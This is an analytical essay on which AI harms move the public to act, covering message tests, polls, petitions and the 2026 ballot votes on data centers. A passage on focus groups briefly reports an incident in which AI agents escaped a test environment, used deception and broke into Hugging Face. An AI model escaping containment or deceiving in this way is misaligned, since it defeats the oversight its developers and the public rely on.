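Sampling error is a minor problem. With about 3,540 showings, the margin of error on one message's score is roughly 0.02 if every choice is independent, and about 0.05 if each person judges a message the same way every time they see it.

The small number of messages matters more, because three sentences have to represent everything a campaigner could write about a theme. If the therapist message scored −0.3 and the other two mental health messages scored 0, the theme would average −0.1, and replacing that one message could move the theme up the table. One or two badly chosen messages could also have lowered extinction's score, although its low rank in so many groups makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

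MaxDiff scores are also relative. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all the messages must average about zero, and some will be negative even if every message would move people to act. Suppose 12 people in 100 would come to a meeting after reading a leaflet about jobs, 11 after one about children and 10 after one about extinction, but only 2 would come without a leaflet. If most people find the extinction leaflet slightly less convincing than the other two, they will repeatedly pick it as worst, and it will score far below the others even though it would bring almost as many people to the meeting.

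The test didn't include a control group that saw no message, so it couldn't show whether extinction messages have any effect. The low score therefore doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that these messages "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public".

Respondents were also judging the messages, which is different from acting on them. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job security as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A leaflet about jobs could therefore win a MaxDiff test and still lead readers to sign up for a course rather than go to a meeting. On children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides had been in the news because of their conversations with chatbots.

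The test left out electricity prices and deepfakes, so it can't place either of them above or below extinction.

The paper is a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, all of which want the public to press for rules on AI. In a footnote, the researchers say they were among the people moved to act by early warnings of "mortal danger", so they had little reason to want those warnings to fail. But they wrote all 18 messages themselves, and they use the results to argue for a strategy built on concrete harms.

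### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI helps to build better AI, faster and faster, feels unrealistic even to someone who follows each step. The third is the self-reference effect, which means that people tend to engage with and remember information that relates to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people can relate the idea only to films about killer robots.

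The team took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

The test results are evidence against the explanation that people avoid thinking about death. The theme of weapons of mass destruction reminds people of death on a huge scale, but it did better than inequality and mental health. The theme of children came second, even though it quickly led focus groups to discuss two teenagers who had died. Poor understanding of exponential growth also explains little, unless it affects forecasts of extinction much more than forecasts of job loss. It might, because AI could take many jobs without improving nearly as fast as extinction would require.

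The lack of personal reference fits the results better. It could explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, the same way, because millions of people then still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

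*If Trying to Communicate About AI Risks, Make It Vivid* also provides a little experimental support. The study compared scenarios with an identifiable victim with scenarios that described victims as statistics. People were more concerned after reading about an identifiable victim, mainly because the risk seemed more vivid, but the difference was only 0.06 points.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. If so, they don't need psychological defenses to dismiss a leaflet warning about it. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated extinction as less likely than immediate harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research in which the public and experts considered catastrophic risks from AI improbable.

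A gentler message might help campaigners if people are avoiding thoughts of death, but people who don't believe AI could cause extinction need evidence. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking respondents how likely they think each harm is, then looking only at those who find extinction as likely as job loss. If extinction still came last in that group, something other than disbelief would have to explain it.

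### A warning and an incident

Two rounds of American focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that disbelief matters a great deal. They used a dial test, in which people turn a dial up or down as they hear a message so researchers can see which passages persuade them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

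The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with rules that the government could introduce. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the part about catastrophe cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

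In the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real event in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment, used deception and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had "a sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed the future risks as fearmongering.

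The story gave participants a reason to believe that AI could escape human control, as the simpler explanation would predict. It didn't make death easier to think about or give them a personal connection to AI takeover.

But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't impressed AI users, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary omits the dial scores and the number of participants, so readers can't check whether "sizable" is accurate.

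Films came up in both studies. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that Hollywood makes AI takeover look like a matter for superheroes. When participants in the second round heard about Hugging Face, they brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests this may be because the new script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Perhaps films make a warning easier to follow when the listener also hears about a real case, and make it sound silly otherwise.

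In the first round, participants favored all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and more say for citizens over data centers. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

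Engagious also tested a pro-AI script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be a good tutor for children. This result might reflect how people feel about AI or how the script was written.

### Five messages in Britain

*UK Compass* reports a larger dial test in Britain. The research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, and YouGov collected the data. Respondents listened to recordings of five messages and moved a dial between 0 and 100, where 50 was neutral. They also rated each message after they had had time to think.

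Four of the messages called, respectively, for an independent AI regulator, payment for creators whose work AI companies use, a say for workers, and an agile approach that favors innovation. The "long-term" message was about preventing "runaway risks" and keeping AI under human control. This is close to a warning about extinction, but milder than telling people that everyone might die.

| Message | Dial after 10 seconds | Dial at the end | Rating afterwards |
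|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 61.8 | – | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | 61.4 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Workers | 61.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Innovation and growth | 62.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| Long-term risk | 53.9 | 66.1 | above 67.1 |

The long-term message had the lowest dial score at both the start and the end. *UK Compass* describes it as an argument that people don't engage with, and notes that its score briefly slipped to 49.7 after the recording finished.

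The message still ended well above neutral and less than 3 points behind the ones about workers and innovation. It also gained 12.2 points after the first ten seconds, more than the messages about the regulator (10.8), workers (6.9) or innovation (6.2). Much of its deficit appeared in those ten seconds, before most of the argument. A better opening might have closed the gap, though a message that starts low also has more room to rise.

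The long-term message recovered further when people had time to think. It must have overtaken the innovation message, which had the lowest rating afterwards. Among a group the researchers call Alarmed Populists, the long-term message reached 77, only 2 points below the message about a regulator. This pattern is more useful for planning a public meeting, where people have an hour to consider an argument, than for buying a 15-second advertisement.

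In the focus groups, people mostly rejected the long-term argument because they didn't believe it. One woman compared it to the Y2K scare. Another said people could simply pull the plug. Neither seemed to be avoiding the thought of death.

*UK Compass* concludes that the best messages name a specific actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. The advice is sensible, but five recordings can't establish it because they also differed in subject, wording and tone. The workers message had all three elements and the innovation message named no one, but their scores were almost equal at the end of the dial test and differed clearly only in the ratings afterwards.

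Reactions to the workers message also show that a theme shouldn't be judged by one wording. The message opened with a patriotic appeal and accused global corporations of replacing British workers and sending the profits overseas. In one focus group, most people gave it 4 out of 5. In two later groups of professionals, five of the nine participants independently objected to the opening. They agreed that workers needed protection, and an employment lawyer suggested keeping the substance but replacing the patriotic appeal with references to workers in hospitals, warehouses and call centers.

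### Audiences that respond to extinction

Extinction messages have had more success with politicians. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues against using them on the public. But it reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. A briefing gives a campaigner time to answer objections, and a politician can support a cause without ranking it above the cost of living. However, nobody randomly assigned other parliamentarians to a briefing about jobs, so concrete harms might have persuaded even more of them.

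The public's response may also be changing. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning about an AI apocalypse reached over 100 million accounts on the social network X. Fortune (2026) took this reach and the reactions of Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as a sign that politicians could now talk about extinction without embarrassment. Coxon's warning could build on a backlash against AI that did not exist when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar warning in 2023.

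The warning's hundred million views don't show how many people it persuaded, and some users surely shared it to mock it. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues and *UK Compass* both collected their data in late 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents. If disbelief is the main obstacle, extinction messages should do better in a repeat of either test. Concrete harms have been in the news too, so extinction messages could become more persuasive and still come last.

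### A British trial and Andrew Ng's objection

The test that comes closest to measuring action is a 2026 randomized trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes its results. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index of this willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

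More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a MaxDiff choice, but the post doesn't break the signatures down by harm. Extinction's index score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that it produced 14% as many signatures as the environment.

Splitting the sample by harm would also leave fairly small subsamples. The group's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight conditions in each country. If the trial kept to eight, each had about 430 people, and a 25% signing rate in one condition would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

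Job loss came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The countries differ, and the American test, by Trippenbach and colleagues, didn't include a message about the environment, so job loss had less competition. The tests also measured different things. The American focus groups suggested that job loss may be easy to recognize as a serious problem but hard to do anything about, whereas residents can ask a council to reject a data center.

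Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. A data center and a chatbot that harms a child both have owners people can be angry with. Campaigners often describe extinction as something AI might do, with no one to blame, although they could just as well name the companies taking the risk. Having someone to blame may make people angry and so move them to act, but the people who became angry may have been readier to act in the first place.

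Social Change Lab's trial is almost certainly the British study that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, criticized in 2026. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he credits the *AI Panic* blog for pointing him to a large study by "a UK group", in which extinction largely failed to alarm people while warfare and the environment did better. The blog's author, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had covered a study with the title *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*

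Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He argues that lobbyists, politicians and companies then spread the messages that work, and that the one-sided alarm leads to bad laws. As an example, he says oil companies stoked fear of nuclear power, which led to more air pollution and millions of premature deaths. He also thinks people already greatly overestimate the environmental harm of data centers.

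This objection has some force, because a message test measures whether people find a claim persuasive, and a false claim can do as well as a true one. The argument that AI makes people dumber didn't persuade people, so Engagious dropped it, and the summary doesn't cover whether it was true. A campaigner who switches from extinction to water use because it is more persuasive should at least check the facts about water.

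The funding proposal contains a partial answer to Ng, although it was written for donors. It cites polls in which majorities are already concerned about AI and support stronger rules, and the research would examine why so few of these people take part in campaigns. On that view, the tests help people act on worries they already have. This answers the charge of manufacturing fear better than the charge of one-sidedness, since the proposal promises campaigners results they can use "immediately".

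Supporters of AI test messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the business consultancy Teneo, looks for the arguments most likely to win Britons over to faster adoption of AI. It says the right arguments can shift opinion enough to materially affect Teneo's clients' businesses. Anyone who distrusts AI's critics for testing messages has the same reason to distrust its supporters. Ng's rule is to ask whether a group's position is consistent or changes with whatever alarms the public at the time, and people could apply it to the industry as well as to its critics.

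## From support for a policy to votes, payments and protest

People can support a rule without doing anything more, and nearly everyone supports some rules for AI. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% disagreed. Some 91% said guardrails for AI were important, including 74% who called them very important. The next month, Ortutay and Sanders reported that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

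Public support for policies on extinction risk differs little from support for policies on concrete harms. In AP-NORC's polling that autumn, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control were about equally popular as government priorities. One has to look for larger differences in actions that take time or money or cause inconvenience.

### Stop, slow down or regulate

Many people want AI to develop more slowly, but fewer want it to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

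Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, a group that favors AI regulation, reports a June 10–11 survey of 1,007 likely voters, who each made three choices. The ban would temporarily make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's. The guardrails would require companies to take safety measures against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control.

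| Choice | Stricter option | Looser option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner can truthfully report that 63% prefer a ban, and an AI company that 21% do. Most of the 63% seem to want some kind of regulation, and a ban was the only kind their question offered. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also found 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. Many of those supporters might also have accepted a weaker policy.

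Opposing arguments may also reduce support. In AIPI's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Neither question mentioned a drawback. When respondents read arguments for and against a policy, 59% supported government safety testing and 55% supported shared international standards. The policies differ, so the arguments may not explain the whole gap, but any real campaign for an off switch would face opposing arguments too.

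### What people say they would give up

People are more willing to support AI regulation than to use less AI, though using less is one of the few sacrifices almost anyone could make. Desmarais, in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reports a King's College London survey of over 4,500 people in Britain, in which 66% of the general public wanted tighter regulation of AI companies and 53% wanted a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Almost half of respondents said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but only 26% said they would not use AI in the future, and 43% said they would.

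Americans show a similar gap between their opinions of AI and their use of it. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found that favorable views of AI had fallen dramatically since December, but most Americans said they used it at least once a day. Most also wanted to slow or halt data center construction, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for them than giving up a tool they use at work.

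*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether a warning about AI's environmental effects could change people's plans as well as their opinions. The 2,142 American participants read either nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts described environmental benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and two described costs, such as electricity use rivaling that of whole countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

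The negative texts changed people's beliefs much more than their support for a policy. On a scale from −100 to 100, people's view of AI's environmental impact fell by 29 points. Support for more regulation, which stood at 42 in the control group, rose by 5 points on a scale of the same length.

The results for people's own plans were mixed. The negative texts lowered intended future use of AI by 9 points, but they had no clear effect on whether people expected to buy a premium chatbot subscription, and they did not put people off AI-enabled thermostats, fridges, security cameras or washing machines. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that pessimism "does not deter adoption". The positive texts made people keener on a subscription and on most of the appliances.

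That conclusion is a little too broad, since the negative texts did reduce intended use. Those texts were also about AI in general, while the positive ones were about energy-saving technology in buildings, so it isn't surprising that only the positive ones affected the choice of a thermostat. Only 397 people answered the question about canceling a subscription, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Participants also didn't have to cancel, buy or stop using anything.

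Although the negative texts covered only energy and emissions, readers became 11 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general. Effects on humanity include much more than extinction, but the result fits the idea that worry about one harm can spread to others. The texts didn't mention household bills, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a warning about electricity prices.

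Few surveys compare people's willingness to act on different AI harms. In Social Change Lab's British trial, people were most willing to act on environmental harm, less willing on job loss and least willing on extinction. Politico's question about higher bills measured people's refusal to pay for a data center, not their willingness to pay for a campaign against one.

### Signing a petition

The best measure of the gap between what people say they support and what they do comes from an experiment on automation. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents could choose one of three Change.org petitions, or none. One called for protecting workers from automation and AI, another for promoting the technology, and the third for doing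 both.

Almost 43% (roughly 4,900 people) said they intended to sign a petition, and about 3% (340 people) did. That is about one signer for every 14 people who said they would sign.

In the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, by contrast, about 70% of the people who said they would sign a petition did so, and most of the others had changed their minds over the following months. Respondents in the automation experiment had little time to change their minds between choosing a petition and seeing the link to it, so most of the drop must have come from people who never intended to follow through or didn't want to make the effort.

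Signing the automation petitions took more effort than Battiston and colleagues had wanted. The polling company wouldn't let them put the link next to the question, so it appeared on the last screen, and respondents then had to go to another website. The Dutch petition also had a well-known national movement behind it. Each automation petition had about 30 signatures, all fake, which the researchers had added so that early signers wouldn't worry about standing out.

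Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3% signing rate would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That is far too high as a forecast for a campaign, because every respondent was shown a petition, while an organizer would first have to reach 230 million people.

### More support, but no more signatures

The same experiment tested whether political messages about automation would mobilize people. Before answering the questions on policy and petitions, some respondents read a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

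The table gives the changes from the control group in percentage points. In that group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

A warning about jobs therefore won more support for government action without making people more willing to sign a petition. The success of job messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' MaxDiff test is thus not proof that they mobilize people. The experiment reports its petition results, while Hoes and Gilardi's article on extinction headlines leaves such results out.

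Battiston and colleagues suggest that hearing a politician's case weakens people's existing beliefs, and that uncertainty about who will win and lose from AI makes the issue hard to campaign on. Another possible explanation is that each statement ended with the politician promising to deal with the matter, so some readers may have felt less need to act. A union organizer would be more likely to tell people that nothing will happen unless they act.

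When the researchers contacted 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had also disappeared. The American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, and one short statement is much weaker than a campaign. The survey also predates most of the recent growth in worry about AI, so a job warning might do more to mobilize people now.

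People can sincerely support a policy even if they are reluctant to act alone. Anthis and colleagues point out that many people vote to make recycling mandatory, although few recycled before they had to. One person who gives up AI loses its benefits without affecting the industry, whereas a law applies to everyone. On that reasoning, people who wouldn't join a boycott might still vote for restrictions.

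### Votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in some American towns and counties voted on local measures about data centers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 such measures in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 and received about 190,000 of roughly 260,000 votes (73%).

Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both give a lower count of 41 measures, and Reason reports that data centers won two of them. Lundry's count is probably the most complete, because it is later and comes from a tracker he built for these votes. In all three counts, data centers lost a large majority of the measures.

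Some voters overruled their local governments. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, overturned a deal for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin.

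Voters restricted data centers by larger margins when the measure asked about them directly. Lundry groups 46 of the measures by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
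| Rule on process that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for data centers seeking a tax break and passed with 87%.

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture. But different towns voted on different measures, and all seven moratoriums were in Maine, so the comparison isn't an experiment. The average for process rules is also low largely because of Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the average is 57%.

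In a poll that Lundry cites, Stockton University avoided the problem by asking New Jersey voters about data centers in three places. Voters split 40% to 40% on them nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

The extra 25 points of opposition to nearby data centers in the poll must come mostly from the effects of living near one or from wanting a say over it. Someone who fears that data centers will be used to build AI that escapes human control has as much reason to oppose a distant one as a nearby one. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University, quoted by EconoTimes, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

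Other evidence points to electricity bills and local control. In a survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15% for harms from AI, 15% for strain on the grid and 13% for water use. The feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected the vote of 28%, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports concern about electricity costs and local control.

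The gap between what people said and what they did was wide for the petition but small for the ballot measures. In the NBC News and CBS News exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, close to the 73% who voted for restrictions across the 47 measures. Voting on a measure takes seconds for someone already filling out a ballot. The two figures cover different people, though, because the measures were only in places where somebody had cared enough to put the question on the ballot. Those places may have been more hostile to data centers from the start.

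### Whether data centers decided any races

It is much harder to tell whether data centers changed anyone's vote for a candidate. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers had been a major or crucial factor when they chose a candidate for Congress, including 23% who said crucial. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and about one in four called AI data centers crucial. But only 3% named data centers as their most important issue in TrueDot's survey, and 3% named AI data centers in an October NBC poll.

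An experiment in TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters helps to explain the difference. TrueDot asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked how much only if they said yes, and 33% reported an influence. With about 975 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points.

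People seem more likely to say an issue mattered when the question assumes that it did. If NBC's question had the same effect, the true share behind its 56% would be closer to a third. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and has an interest in low figures, which is a good reason to be wary of the survey's 3%. It is less of a reason to doubt the 24-point gap, because randomly splitting respondents between the wordings would reveal a wording effect regardless of who paid.

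Candidates who attacked data centers won some prominent races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio".

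All of them were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but those Republicans still mainly voted Republican. Because majorities of both parties share this position, it doesn't give most people a reason to switch parties.

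A few voters switching sides could still matter in a close race. If 3% of Ohio's voters had chosen Brown because of data centers and would otherwise have voted Republican, the issue would have changed the margin by 6 points, enough to decide the result. If two-thirds of them would have voted for Brown anyway, it would have changed the margin by only 2 points. The exit polls don't distinguish these cases, because none shows how people would have voted if data centers had not been an issue.

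Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited by Reason. The magazine suggests that Democrats had trouble standing out because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Campaigns may also have run these ads in districts where they were already struggling. Either explanation could be true whether the issue helped Democrats or did nothing for them.

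Groups with a stake in the issue prefer to cite a party's advantage on it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, which campaigns on climate policy, credits Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. A party can have a large advantage on an issue without gaining any votes from it if the people who prefer its position already supported the party.

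None of this evidence separates views on AI from views on data centers. NBC asked about both in one question, and the local measures were about buildings, zoning and power. The election is strong evidence that people will vote against a data center near their homes, but it is almost no evidence of how they would vote on job loss, chatbots or extinction, which were not on those ballots.

### Lawsuits, strikes and petitions

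People worried about other harms have mostly used other methods, including lawsuits over chatbots. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI in October 2024, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The next month, Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee. A lawsuit takes years and makes a family's worst experience public, so very few parents will sue, even if many worry about their children.

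Campaigners against sexual deepfakes won a federal law without a mass movement. Teenage victims and their families lobbied for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it in May.

Workers have given up pay to strike partly over automation. About 11,500 film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days, with automation among the main disputes. Pay was a central issue in both strikes, so these figures don't measure opposition to automation alone.

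Online petitions have drawn more people than any other form of action over extinction and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems drew more than 30,000 signatures. Its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence drew more than 100,000. Street protests have been far smaller. One outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew only a few dozen people. A few activists have gone much further. In September 2025, one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

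### Why these totals can't rank the harms

The votes against data centers, about 190,000, represent a far larger share of the people who could have taken part than the 100,000 signatures against superintelligence. Only people who lived where one of the 47 measures was on the ballot could vote, and only in a single election, while anyone in the world with an internet connection could sign the statement for months. Voting also required less effort from each person, because the question was already on the ballot.

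Organizers also make a large difference. A union has a membership list, paid staff and a vote that commits its members to act together, so thousands of people can strike over automation even if many of them care mostly about wages. A parent worried about a chatbot has no such organization unless somebody builds one. A national movement asked people to join the Dutch missile demonstration, but nobody has asked most people who worry about extinction to do anything.

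Opponents of data centers also have easier targets. Wilmington's residents knew which council had made the decision, which land it covered and when they could vote to reverse it. Residents who fear losing their jobs to AI may not know which company will build the system that replaces them, and no council can prevent the extinction that others fear. Residents who waited until December would also have missed their chance to vote on the data center, whereas people can put off signing a petition against superintelligence.

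Money can raise or lower the totals. Developers can pay for advertising against a local measure, advocacy groups can pay people to collect signatures, and a lawyer may take a family's case for a share of any damages. A campaign can therefore grow because it has found a donor, even if people are no more worried than before.

A fairer comparison would hold these things constant. One organization could deliver leaflets about the same public meeting to randomly chosen streets in one town and count how many people came from each street. Some leaflets would be about electricity prices, some about children and chatbots, and some about extinction, while others would announce the meeting without mentioning a harm. All of them would need to make the same request.

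## What the evidence implies for organizing around each harm

Nobody has run that leaflet trial, so an organizer has to choose a harm using polls, message tests and past campaigns. Besides how many people worry about a harm, the organizer needs to know whether it relates to a problem people already put first, whether they have someone to blame, and whether they can act through a court, council or ballot.

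People who campaign about jobs or electricity have little reason to continue once they win what they asked for, which is a problem for anyone who hopes their campaign will also reduce the risk of extinction.

### Jobs

Job loss may well be the most widespread worry. At least 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce jobs or job opportunities, and in Blue Rose Research's March polling, 72% were concerned that AI would drive down wages "for people like you". The worry about wages connects the issue to the cost of living, which far more people name as a national problem.

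In the same polling, 55% thought tech companies should be financially responsible for the American jobs that AI eliminates, while 24% thought they should profit as much as the market allows. But employers decide whether to replace workers, and in the United States doing so is usually legal. Unions can bargain over automation, though only about one in ten American workers belongs to one. Other workers have no obvious forum for raising the issue, and focus-group participants tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

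A survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 also suggests that people see work as less of a matter for government. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Respondents preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Support for regulation didn't differ significantly by occupation, so there is no sign that the most exposed workers already form a bloc.

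When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses, 54% chose creating well-paid jobs, 17% chose income support and 15% wanted no intervention. None of these would slow AI, and a jobs program funded by a tax on AI companies would depend on those companies staying profitable. The poll didn't offer slower AI adoption as an option, so it can't show how many people would have chosen it.

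### Children

About 61% of Americans expect AI to harm children's safety online. Hardly anyone names children's needs as the country's biggest problem, but most parents surely put their own children ahead of any national problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, in which 52% of parents worried about their child befriending an AI and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one.

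That survey predates the news of Adam Raine's death. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about chatbots and suicide spread in late August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the search data only as an illustration, because searches jump with the news, but the stories seem to have made some people think about regulating AI.

These cases have named victims and companies that families can sue. Few parents have a case of their own, but the rest can support those families, lobby a legislature or ask a school board to keep chatbots out of class. Many people in Engagious's sessions also had a more general concern about AI's effect on children's education and development.

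An age limit on chatbots would probably satisfy many of these people, although the polls don't show that it would. It would leave the models unchanged for everyone old enough to use them. A court judgment could do more, because a company that has to pay damages has a reason to change how its product behaves.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes ranked first in YouGov's spring survey, with 63% of respondents very concerned, but they are hard to organize around. Blame usually falls on whoever made the fake, often an anonymous stranger, and a victim would naturally turn to the police or the website. Congress has already passed a law on sexual deepfakes almost unanimously, without a mass movement demanding it.

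Campaigners can still press for action on cloned voices and fake political videos, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not include deepfakes in their message test, so we can't tell from it whether people would turn up. A ban on certain images also would not slow the companies building the most powerful AI systems, because they could comply and continue their work.

### Electricity prices

Worry about electricity was less widespread at first. In early 2026, 38% of Americans expected AI to be bad for household utility costs, though many had no opinion. By May, more than half of registered voters blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices, up from 28% the previous August, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026). Data centers had moved from near the bottom to the top of a list of about a dozen causes.

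Data centers are only partly responsible for the rise in electricity prices. Average prices rose 21% in the two years before ChatGPT came out, and Heatmap reports that data centers have so far added to prices in only a few areas.

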